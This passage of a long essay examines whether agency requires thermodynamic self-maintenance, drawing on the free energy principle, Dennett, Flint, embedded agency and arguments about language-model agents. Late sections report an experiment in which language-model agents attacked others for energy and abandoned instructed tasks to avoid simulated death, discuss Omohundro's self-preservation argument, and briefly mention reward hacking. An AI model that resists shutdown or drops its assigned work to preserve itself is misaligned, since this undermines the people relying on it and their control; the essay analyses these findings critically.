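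The principle also does not easily distinguish what is usual for an organism from what is good for it. In people with long-standing high blood pressure, the reflex that steadies the pressure adjusts to the higher level and keeps it there. If the expected states are the ones a body is usually in, the reflex counts as working perfectly, even though the pressure is damaging the person's arteries. One could choose a model in which healthy pressure is the expected state, but then the standard of health comes from whoever chose the model.

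Nave also objects to the idea of a fixed set of states. A machine keeps the same parts and follows the same rules throughout, but an organism replaces its parts and changes what it can do. She argues that no equations written in advance could cover all these changes, and that closure of constraints describes organisms better. Her 2025 book, *A Drive to Survive*, again argues that the principle and its cybernetic predecessors cannot adequately explain living organisms, according to New Books Network's summary.

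The claim about equations may be too strong. If physicists could track every atom in a caterpillar and its surroundings, the same equations would presumably still apply after it became a butterfly. But the physicists would also need to know which atoms belonged to the insect at each stage. The free energy principle assumes the answer, because it begins by dividing the world into internal, external and blanket states.

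### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

Organisms grow, age and die, so they are not in a steady state over a whole lifetime. One response is to apply the principle only to shorter periods, in which an adult body changes little. Another is to use the later version in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), which is based on whole paths through time. This version does not assume a steady state, but it still needs a Markov blanket.

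Friston argued in 2013 that blankets should arise wherever things affect each other only at short range. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, reviews several objections to this. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues showed in 2022 that, in a class of simple systems, blankets arise only when the connections between the parts are unusually sparse. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected in the same year that the literature confuses blankets in statistical models with physical boundaries. Vicente Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that someone who draws a blanket after the fact can redescribe any dynamics as inference.

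Pearson then tested the assumption on a simulated chemical system. One substance, U, flows in steadily, and another, V, turns U into more V. V gathers in spots that grow, divide, compete for U and die. The spots look like good candidates for having blankets. Pearson took about 96,000 snapshots of individual spots and measured the concentration of V in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside it. The proposed blanket was the flow of both chemicals across the boundary.

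If this flow were a blanket, the core and the ring would have been independent once the flow was known. Instead, the information they shared rose from 0.075 to 0.130 nats. Pearson attributes this to the flow's dependence on the difference between the two sides. If we know that two numbers differ by three, we can work out either from the other, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Using the concentrations at the boundary instead of the flow reduced the shared information by only about a fifth.

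Pearson got a better result with a thicker surrounding band, about as wide as a spot's radius. Given the chemistry of that band, the core shared almost no further information with the region beyond. But the same was true of empty circles of the same size placed between the spots, and a narrower band was enough for them. So this kind of blanket is a feature of the chemical field and does not distinguish a spot from the background.

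The test has limits. The principle assumes noise, but the equations contain none, and Pearson compared the inside and outside at single moments, using averages instead of complete states. Some other set of variables might still form a blanket. A defender would have to identify it and show that average internal and external states match up in a regular way, because the inferential reading requires both.

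Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might expect if it measured something important to the spot. However, a simple measure of how far each spot's shape differed from the average rose and fell in almost the same way. Pearson could not calculate a thermodynamic free energy, which is not well defined for these spots because the main reaction in the model runs in only one direction, which would make entropy production infinite.

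### A principle rather than a test

Friston's answer to the pendulum objection is that the principle was never meant to pick out agents. In *If I Exist, I Have Adapted* (Friston and Sobrado, 2026), he calls it a method, not a theory, and compares it with Hamilton's principle of least action, from which physicists derive the motion of bodies. Applying the free energy principle means starting from the fact that something exists in its characteristic states and deriving how such a thing must behave, rather than explaining an action by saying that it helps someone survive. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) similarly calls the principle a descriptive equivalence.

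This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the pendulum as a counterexample. Hamilton's principle applies to stones and birds alike, and nobody thinks this refutes it. But anyone who gives this answer can no longer claim that the free energy principle explains what is special about self-maintaining systems. Nave was responding to larger claims, including Friston's suggestion in 2019 that one could derive everything of interest about life from the free energy principle.

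Defenders then look for agents among the systems that the principle covers. Friston and colleagues sort "particles", their term for anything with a blanket, into *inert* ones, which have no active states, and *active* ones, which do. A *strange* particle is an active one whose active states affect its internal states only through what it senses afterwards, so one can describe it as inferring what it is doing. Friston and colleagues count strange particles as agents.

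This condition alone seems too easy to meet. The chip in a digital thermostat switches a heater on through a relay. If the relay sends no signal back, the chip registers the result only when the room warms up, so the thermostat appears to meet the condition. Yet in the interview with Sobrado, Friston says that things capable of inferring their own actions lie "beyond thermostats, viruses and small insects", so something more than the pattern of connections must exclude the thermostat.

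The most likely candidate is *temporal depth*, which is how far into the future a system's model reaches. Friston tells Sobrado that even a minimal agent models the consequences of its possible actions and selects among them. In de Vries's version, each possible sequence of actions, u, has an *expected free energy*, G(u), which is lower if the sequence is likely to lead to preferred outcomes or reduce uncertainty. The probability of choosing a sequence is proportional to e^(−G(u)). If a lizard can either cross to a sunny rock (G = 1) or stay in the shade (G = 3), it crosses with a probability of 88 per cent. A passage quoted in *refinement of active inference agency ontology* sets a higher standard for intentional behaviour, which must start from an intended end and work backwards to the next step.

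Temporal depth separates a planning animal from a pendulum, but it does not follow from the principle and has to be added to it, because the three assumptions also hold for things that do not plan. Kenny shows how a system can predict and plan by standard statistical methods without using expected free energy, and notes that the principle does not precisely define that quantity.

### Is temporal depth thermodynamic?

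Neither of the proposed marks of agency is defined in terms of energy. One concerns which states influence which others, and the other, temporal depth, concerns what a model covers. Any physical system that plans has to use some thermodynamic free energy, but so do systems that don't plan, such as refrigerators.

Temporal depth and self-maintenance can also occur separately. A chess program examines positions many moves ahead but does nothing to maintain the computer it runs on. *E. coli* rebuilds nearly all of itself, but it steers by comparing present chemical concentrations with those of the last few seconds. If agency requires planning, the bacterium is probably not an agent, although most thermodynamic accounts treat it as the standard example of one.

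*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) tries to restore the connection with physics. It argues that the principle describes living agents through the physical behaviour of their hardware. The natural variability of a digital simulation's internal states, however, does not drive its behaviour, even if its program minimises free energy. On this view, a simulated lizard would not be an agent in the relevant sense even if it made the same plans as a real one. That would be a thermodynamic condition on agency, but it goes beyond the three assumptions from which de Vries derives the principle. De Vries instead treats minimising variational free energy as a computation that engineers can build into a robot.

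## Defining goal-directedness without energy

If planning is a computation, it may not matter what carries it out or where the energy comes from. Several philosophers and AI researchers define goal-directed systems by what the systems do, or would do in other circumstances, without mentioning energy. The thermostat is a good test for these definitions because most people understand how it works and it does nothing to maintain itself.

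### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one works it out from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will work as its designer intended. People expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time, for example, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The *intentional stance* has four steps:

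1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really has beliefs and desires. Whether the strategy works is an objective fact, but one can discover it only by trying the strategy.

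Dennett applies the strategy to a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. He applies it too to clams, to apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come, and to lightning, which "wants" to find the best way to the ground. The word "voluminously" matters because the strategy yields only one or two predictions about lightning and not many more about a thermostat.

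*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the *unity condition*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all this behaviour and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food therefore identifies a pattern that chemical explanations do not capture. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch. This mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing.

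*Grokking the Intentional Stance* argues that, for AI safety, people should stop debating whether a system is an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one. This is good advice for anyone who has to predict the system, but it doesn't explain why treating something as an agent works so much better for bacteria than for stones. Thermodynamic accounts are an attempt to explain this difference.

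### Optimising systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so when disturbed. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's predictions. One of Flint's examples is a computer finding the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. A satellite is not an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

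A house with a heater and a thermostat meets the definition. Suppose the house loses 200 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside, and the heater can supply 6,000 watts. The house will return to 20 °C after someone opens and closes a window, as long as it is −10 °C or warmer outside. The definition applies to the house, heater and thermostat together. Flint thinks the question of which part does the optimising often has no answer, just as nobody can say whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

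A ball in a valley also meets the definition. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and rolls back if someone moves it. Flint accepts this and calls it a weak degree of optimisation. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. *Defining optimization* calls cases like the ball "boring optimization" and says that most definitions have trouble with them. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, distinguishes agents from the ball by saying that agents are "trying" to bring about a change, but "trying" is the word that needs explaining.

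The ball is a harder case than Flint allows, because without friction it would roll back and forth forever. When friction brings a one-kilogram ball to rest a metre below its starting point, the ball gives off about 10 joules of heat and raises the entropy of its surroundings by about 0.03 joules per kelvin. The ball's position ends up in a small target set, but the molecules of the valley end up in one of a far larger number of arrangements. Flint says that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimising system, since nearly all its possible configurations are close to maximum entropy. The same reasoning would exclude the ball and valley if we described them molecule by molecule. They count as an optimising system only because we describe the ball's position and ignore the heat.

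Requiring that the system need a supply of free energy to reach its target would exclude the ball, since it rolls down even without the power supply that the house needs to stay warm. But a hydraulic ram pump would still qualify as goal-directed, because it fills its tank from any starting level and refills it after someone takes a bucketful. The requirement would also exclude the robot on days when the ball rolls down unaided, although the robot's goal is the same as on other days.

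Flint's distinction between *dualistic* systems and others is more useful for telling a thermostat from an organism. In a dualistic system, one part optimises another. A robot moving a vase copes well if someone moves the vase, but changing a single bit of its memory can disable it. A tree has no such division, and it can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down. So one can test part of self-maintenance without measuring energy, by damaging the mechanism and seeing whether the system still reaches its target. A thermostat with a cut wire no longer does, while a bacterium replaces many of its damaged proteins.

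### Acting differently if actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right on ice and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time by going right and 30 per cent by going left. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left.

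This test excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. It also excludes the ball, which follows the slope under it wherever that slope leads.

The thermostat also fails. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They regard this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

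By the causal test, *E. coli* is much like the thermostat, because it keeps swimming towards some chemicals that it cannot use, although natural selection might change this over many generations. *Azospirillum brasilense* stops swimming towards a chemical that it can no longer use, so the test separates it from both *E. coli* and the thermostat. Self-maintenance accounts separate both bacteria from the thermostat, because both rebuild themselves.

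The blog post *61. Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* also groups bacteria with thermostats as "simple agents" with one fixed goal. It suggests that staying in existence may be too trivial to count as a goal, because everything has to make some effort not to disintegrate. But a stone makes no effort to stay intact, whereas a growing bacterium spends much of its energy doing so.

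### Agents inside their worlds

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that standard theories of rational action treat an agent as if it stood outside its world. They compare such an agent to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy, by contrast, is an *embedded agent*, which means that she lives in the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as it.

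The best-known theory of an agent like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. An AIXI agent considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so it has more computational power than any world it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the world contains a second AIXI agent, the true world is not among those the first one considers.

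Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents, and thermodynamics bears on some of the resulting problems more than others:

| Feature of an embedded agent | Problem it creates | What thermodynamics could add |
|---|---|---|
| No clean inputs and outputs | It is unclear where the agent ends and what its choices are | A boundary around the parts that rebuild one another |
| Smaller than its world | It cannot hold a complete model of the world | A minimum energy for erasing records |
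| Able to reason about and improve itself | It has to trust a successor that may be cleverer than it is | Very little |
| Made of the same kind of parts as its world | Its parts can change or work against one another | The energy needed for repair, but nothing about conflicting goals |

Thermodynamics helps most with defining an agent's boundary, but it solves only part of that problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same program and the same experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as though its decision controlled both. Physics can establish that the robots have separate bodies and batteries, but this doesn't answer the question.

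Energy also sets some limit on thinking. By Landauer's principle, an agent that checked every possible 200-bit program and erased one bit after each would need about 4.6 × 10³⁹ joules, which is what the sun gives off in roughly 380,000 years. A computer that erased almost nothing could avoid most of this energy use, but it would still have to check about 10⁶⁰ programs, so the number of steps matters more than the energy.

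Thermodynamics has no bearing at all on the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note and wants as much money as possible. It looks for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the five if it proves that this pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. It can go wrong like this:

1. Suppose the agent proves the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". It then takes the five.
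2. The first half of the statement is now true. So is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false.
3. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, any statement for which one can prove this is itself provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

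Picking up either note takes the same work. The difficulty is saying what would happen if the agent did something it can prove it will not do.

### Is energy missing from models of agents?

*Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the usual models of agents wrongly leave out energy. In these models, an agent receives information through a Markov blanket, updates its beliefs, and chooses whichever action scores best. The post objects that such an agent would be overwhelmed by information. Twelve numbers can describe how a rigid cube is moving, but most of the information in a video of the cube may concern scratches and lighting. Scratches involve very little mass or energy, so an agent that tracked energy would attend to the cube instead. The post also points out that people eat food and push things, so their inputs and outputs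 include more than information.

The replies in the comments raise three main points:

- *Most energy doesn't matter.* The oceans contain a great deal of energy, but hardly any of it can do work. Agents care about free energy, and they quickly learn to notice it. The post's author answers that free energy is too cheap to constrain anyone with a power socket and a snack cabinet.
- *Conservation of energy is not arbitrary.* The post calls it arbitrary from a computational point of view, and a commenter replies that it follows from simple properties of the world. The author answers that it also requires a particular kind of mechanics, which the usual toy models of agents lack.
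- *The real gap is the cost of computation.* Ideal agents can simulate the whole world, while real ones have to simplify. The author agrees, but denies that information is the right measure of what a simplified model should keep.

The commenter is right about the oceans, and Barandiaran's example of a whispered word also shows that energy is a poor guide to importance. The post's remark about food is more promising. Sugar is both a signal and a fuel for a bacterium, but an agent that only exchanges information can't starve. Sowinski and colleagues had to give their simulated forager a supply of fuel before its information could help it survive.

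One commenter cites an earlier attempt to connect the two subjects, *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008) by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It starts from the fact that the laws of physics never merge two states of a closed system into one. Suppose X has eight possible states and Y has four. X begins in state 1 and Y could be in any of its states, so the pair has four possibilities. The system then changes so that Y is always in state 1 and X is in state 2, 4, 6 or 8. There are still four possibilities, but the uncertainty has moved from Y to X, which is how Yudkowsky says a refrigerator works.

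Yudkowsky then applies the same rule to minds. Knowing about something means being in a state that correlates with it, and he argues that a system can gain such a correlation only by interacting with the thing and doing thermodynamic work. Otherwise, Maxwell's demon could break the second law. He concludes that every rational mind does work in the physicist's sense, and that nobody can form accurate beliefs without observing.

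"Work" is too strong a word for some of these cases. A thermometer comes to match the temperature of a room because heat flows into it spontaneously. It gains information and total entropy rises, but no work is needed to drive the process. The argument shows that thermometers as well as minds increase total entropy when they gain knowledge. The LessWrong commenter objects for a different reason, that accurate beliefs would require observation even in worlds where thermodynamics does not hold.

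### A goal-seeker in a world without energy

One such world is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. A five-cell pattern called a *glider* moves diagonally across an empty grid for ever, and streams of gliders can carry signals. People have used such patterns to build a working general-purpose computer.

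In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines a computer of this kind playing chess, in a pattern of perhaps 10¹³ cells. Someone who knew what the pattern was could predict what it would do next by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, sets a harder task, which is to make an enormous grid end up looking like a smiley face by arranging only the cells in one small corner. The rest of the cells start at random. One way might be to build an AI in the corner that senses its surroundings, forms hypotheses and acts on them. Flint leaves open whether this is possible, because a single stray cell can wreck most machines in Life.

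Suppose someone built a pattern in Life that cleared away debris, repaired itself and produced the face from nearly every random start. It would be an optimising system, and we could predict it well by taking the intentional stance. If it also learned to act differently when its actions had different effects, it would pass the causal test. But the rules of Life do not include energy, so the pattern does no work and cannot meet Kauffman's definition. The computer that displays the grid uses electricity, but it would use about as much to display random cells.

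Empty space is the obvious candidate for a counterpart to free energy in Life, because a growing machine needs it and debris spoils it. A commenter on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* notes that a random grid is at maximum entropy, and argues that AI is possible in our universe only because the universe started with low entropy.

The comparison fails because Life can produce order from disorder without any supply. Of the 512 ways to fill a cell and its eight neighbours, 140 leave the cell on at the next step. If every cell starts on or off with equal probability, 27 per cent are on one step later. The grid's entropy falls from 1 bit per cell to at most 0.85, and entropy doesn't rise anywhere else to compensate. This can happen because different grids can turn into the same grid, which Yudkowsky's rule forbids in our world.

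In Conway's Game of Life, a small pattern called an *eater* destroys a glider that hits it and regains its own shape within a few steps. A physical object that did this repeatedly would have to pass entropy to its surroundings each time. A machine made of parts like eaters could maintain itself in Life without any equivalent of food.

*Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* recommends studying agents in grids with reversible rules, such as Critters, under which different states never lead to the same next state. A machine there could not delete an error, so it would have to push a trace of the error into nearby cells. Those cells would fill up with disorder unless fresh, ordered cells kept arriving. The ordered cells would serve as free energy, even though the rules don't include energy. Comments on the post add that a finite reversible world eventually returns to its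 starting state, so no machine in it can hold a target forever.

Whether a goal-seeker needs free energy, or something like it, therefore depends on the laws of its world. Kauffman asked about *physical* systems, and his answer that an agent must do work may still be right in our world. But if the pattern in Life is an agent, doing work is not part of what agency is.

*On the possibility of deep alignment* gives a reason to deny that simulated agents are really agents. It also predicts that, because they lack true motivation, they will be prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. But living things are prone to something similar. Rats that can stimulate the reward centres of their own brains by pressing a lever will sometimes do so until they starve.

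Closure of constraints transfers to Life more easily than work does. An eater counts as a constraint on a stream of gliders because it stops them and ends up unchanged. A single eater is not a closed set, because it doesn't build any other constraints. But Life allows machines that construct copies of themselves, and a machine that used the same abilities to replace its own damaged parts could be closed without doing any work.

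## Artificial agents that do not maintain themselves

No AI system now in use replaces its own damaged parts, though a machine that does so may be possible in Conway's Game of Life. Factories make the chips that a language model runs on, power stations supply the electricity, and technicians replace the parts that fail. Several philosophers and biologists who tie agency to self-maintenance conclude that these systems are not agents, no matter how much they accomplish.

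### The borrowed-goals argument

Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An agent has goals of its own.
2. Only a system that maintains itself has goals of its own. Its existence depends on what it does, so its activity can go well or badly for the system itself.
3. Present AI systems do not maintain themselves.
4. Their goals therefore belong to the people who design, train and instruct them, and the systems are not agents.

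Jaeger (2023) says in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that nobody told organisms to go on living, whereas engineers gave language models the task of completing text. In his view, an algorithm acts on behalf of an agent or does not act at all. Hamidi and Deacon likewise say that the norms of a system trained by reward are "borrowed, not generated". They think this is true even of a system rewarded for curiosity, because an engineer designed that reward too. The biologist Soto also attributes any apparent agency in machines to the people who made them.

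Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, explain why self-maintenance and action might go together. In the simplest organisms, they argue, the two are aspects of one organisation, and only an observer separates them. A bacterium's swimming, for example, is part of its metabolism. In larger animals that move about, the system that senses and controls movement works separately from metabolism, though metabolism still builds and maintains it. An AI system has no metabolism to build and maintain it.

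Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions from "Defining Agency" to language models:

- *Individuality.* A language model does not produce or sustain itself. It is not even clear what the individual would be. It could be the text in process, the trained network or the computers, which would run just as well without the model.
- *Normativity.* Nothing the model does puts its existence at risk, and the measure of error used in training came from outside. It can often find a mistake in its own output if someone asks, but does not notice it otherwise.
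- *Interactional asymmetry.* The model responds to prompts instead of starting anything. It still meets this condition in part, because each piece of text it produces becomes part of its next input.

Engineers turn a model into what the industry calls an agent by adding features such as memory, planning and tools. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the result to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide his actions. They accept that these additions help the system meet the third condition, but think it still fails the first two.

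### Who keeps the machines running?

The premise that AI systems do not maintain themselves is not quite true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone on the company's own research tasks succeeded in 79 per cent of those that involved monitoring training runs, and in 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running trained models. So language-model agents already do a little of the upkeep of systems like themselves, though they do not make the chips or electricity these systems need.

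Customers pay for what the models do, and the money helps to buy power. A model's usefulness therefore helps to keep it running, but if anything maintains itself in this arrangement, it is the company, with its staff, suppliers and machines. The bacteria inside aphids also depend on a partner, but unlike the models, they build most of their own parts.

Jaeger thinks no algorithm could maintain itself in the way that matters for agency. In a cell, genes specify enzymes, and enzymes copy and read the genes, so the "software" and the "hardware" produce each other. Engineers instead keep software and hardware as separate as they can, so that one computer can run many programs. Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production, but he doubts the simulation could do everything an organism can. He also denies that putting the program in a robot would make it an agent.

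The separation doesn't stop software from affecting the machine it runs on. If a program ran a chip factory and the robots that installed the chips, it would depend on hardware it had helped to make, much as a gene depends on enzymes. A real chip factory relies on thousands of suppliers, so this is far beyond anything that exists. But the obstacle looks practical, and Jaeger's argument holds only if it is one of principle.

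### Does it matter where a goal came from?

A machine's goals cannot be called "borrowed" rather than its own just because they came from somewhere else, since organisms' goals do too. Natural selection gave *E. coli* its tendency to swim towards certain amino acids, and breeders gave sheepdogs their urge to herd.

A sheepdog's herding serves the farmer, but the dog still wants to do it. So it isn't enough to reply that a bacterium's tendencies serve the bacterium, whereas a language model's serve its users. A better reply is that the dog is an individual for whom things can go well or badly, and it wants to herd. On this reply, the origin of a goal doesn't matter, and the problem is that nothing in a language model could own a goal. The argument then depends entirely on its second premise, that only self-maintaining systems can have goals of their own.

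Maintaining itself would not change where an artificial system's other goals came from. Suppose engineers gave a data centre a crew of robots controlled by the language model it hosted, and the robots replaced the chips and built solar panels. The data centre and robots together might then maintain themselves. But when a customer asked the model to fix a program, that goal would still come from the customer. Self-maintenance would add a goal of keeping the data centre going, and the system might own that goal.

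### Long tasks without upkeep

Language-model agents complete work that takes skilled people hours. The testing organisation METR measures this with a *time horizon*, the time skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR first found that time horizons were doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added far longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

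The horizons are uncertain because they depend on estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the rate of growth hardly changed under different ways of handling these estimates. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then be anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

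OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46 per cent of the tasks in its own research that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent seven months earlier. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the estimate is 35 per cent.

Small errors add up when nobody corrects them, which Barandiaran and Almendros gave as a reason to expect agents to fail at long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake has a 13 per cent chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. Current agents do better on software partly because they can run a program, read the error message and try again. The error message acts as a prompt, so a model can now discover many of its mistakes without a person asking it to check.

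An agent working on such a task chooses its own intermediate goals and changes its plan when a command has an unexpected effect, but none of this keeps it in existence. If it fails, it has used about as much electricity as if it had succeeded, and someone can run it again the next day.

### Two things called agency

Whether this refutes the first two premises depends on what "agent" means. If an agent is anything that reaches goals competently across many circumstances, these systems are agents and self-maintenance is not necessary for agency. If an agent must have goals of its own, their success does not refute the premises, because the borrowed-goals argument is compatible with machines reaching the goals people give them.

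In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) had already drawn a similar distinction between *behavioural* autonomy, which concerns what a system can do, and *constitutive* autonomy, which concerns how it maintains itself. *E. coli* has little behavioural autonomy and a great deal of constitutive autonomy, while the reverse is true of language-model agents. Someone deciding whether to give a program access to their files mainly needs to know about its behavioural autonomy, but to judge whether a thing can be worse off for being damaged, they need to know about its constitutive autonomy.

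Jaeger also ties competence to self-maintenance, so his version is not only about words. He lists seven marks of general intelligence and says that algorithms can deal with only reasoning, problem solving and learning. The other four are common sense, setting goals, handling ambiguity and creating new representations of what one knows. The evidence counts against this part of his argument. Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models have passed tests of common sense that researchers had designed to be especially hard for them, and a software task lasting many hours usually involves some ambiguity.

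AI models are still weak roughly where Jaeger would expect them to be. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But training by reward works best where a computer can check the answer, which explains these weaknesses at least as well as a lack of metabolism does.

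### Robots that digest food

Some machines fall between a bacterium and a program on a rented server because they provide some of their own energy. In the 2000s Chris Melhuish, Ioannis Ieropoulos and colleagues in Bristol built a series of robots called EcoBots that run on food. EcoBot-II carried eight fuel cells containing bacteria, and the researchers put a dead fly in each. The bacteria released electrons as they broke down the flies, and these electrons charged a store of electricity. When the store was full, the robot moved a few centimetres towards a light and sent a temperature reading by radio, then waited to recharge. It kept this up for days. A later model, EcoBot-III, could also take in food and water and expel waste.

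An EcoBot supplies the energy for its own movements, so its behaviour is active in the sense of the 1943 classification. But it doesn't use that energy to rebuild its motor, wheels or circuits. Only its bacteria rebuild themselves, and they would do so outside the robot too. Self-maintenance therefore takes more than getting one's own food. An animal also turns its food into muscle and gut.

### Language models that can starve

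Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, ran a simulation in which agents controlled by language models died if they ran out of energy. Each agent lived on a 30-by-30 grid and saw only nearby squares. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and reproducing used 150, while a square with food supplied 50. At each step the program described the situation in words, and the model replied with an action and a short note to itself, which it could read for the next three steps.

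Masumori and Ikegami did not instruct the agents to survive, but did tell them that agents could die and that an agent could "attack and kill" others for their energy. Where food was plentiful, the agents gathered it and reproduced. The researchers then tried two harder situations with eight models.

In the first, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

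In the second, an agent had instructions to fetch treasure from the north. Seven of the eight models always complied when the route was safe. When it led through poison that would soon kill the agent, four models complied only a third of the time, but three of the larger ones, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still complied every time.

Masumori and Ikegami call this evidence of genuine survival instincts that the models picked up from text written by people. The results vary too much between models to support a general instinct. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably only six trials for each model in each situation. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent when the instructions also described the agent as a player in a simulation game. With six trials of each kind, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.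 If the difference is real, the model was probably responding to the kind of story it seemed to be in, since the agent's energy was the same in both versions.

The agents were not maintaining the systems that produced their behaviour. An agent's energy is a number in the simulation program. When it runs out, the program stops querying the model for that agent's actions, but the model itself is unaffected. Sowinski and colleagues simulated a forager with the same kind of energy store, and nobody suggested that the computer running the simulation needed food.

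One of the agents does show what looks like a very simple self-sustaining habit. Masumori and Ikegami print the notes that it left itself over three steps. The two latest begin with the same words, "Continuing strategic environmental assessment", and the second sentence is the same in all three. Each note was among the inputs to the next, and the agent stayed where it was, with food on the neighbouring squares. If such habits can be a source of norms, as Barandiaran and colleagues hold, then either language-model agents can have norms of that kind or such a habit requires more than repetition.

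### Staying in existence as a means

A machine with no stake in its own survival may still have a reason to avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself. A robot that has to fetch coffee, for example, cannot do so if someone turns it off on the way. The robot's survival is a means to a goal it already has, whereas in the argument from precariousness, a system has goals because it needs to keep itself going.

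Changing a robot's goal can show whether it stays on only to achieve that goal or because it needs to maintain itself. If it is told to fetch the coffee and then shut down, it no longer has a reason to stay on after the coffee arrives, but it would still have one if its goals came from a need to maintain itself.

Neither account fits the poison experiment very well. Avoiding the poison did not help the agent fetch the treasure, since an agent that stayed away was certain to fail, and the model's own upkeep did not depend on the choice. The most plausible explanation is imitation, since people in stories usually avoid poison and a model trained on those stories may do so too. The result is the same for anyone relying on the agent, because an imitated fear of death can make it abandon its task just as a real one can.

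### Building self-maintenance in

In response to the borrowed-goals argument, some researchers want to build machines whose own existence is at stake. Hamidi and Deacon want the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a reward, to start from an agent that preserves itself, as the autogen does.

They argue, in part, that survival needs differ in form from rewards, because an animal has to keep its risks within limits, while a reward is to be maximised. Suppose foraging brings in 10 units of food a day with a 2 per cent risk of death, staying at home brings in none with no risk, and the animal can tolerate an average daily risk of 1 per cent. The best plan is to forage on half the days. If a designer replaces the limit with a penalty of p points for dying and a reward of one point per unit of food, a day's foraging scores 10 − 0.02p on average. The animal should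 then forage every day if p is below 500 and never if it is above 500. At exactly 500 all plans score the same, so no penalty makes foraging on half the days the only best plan.

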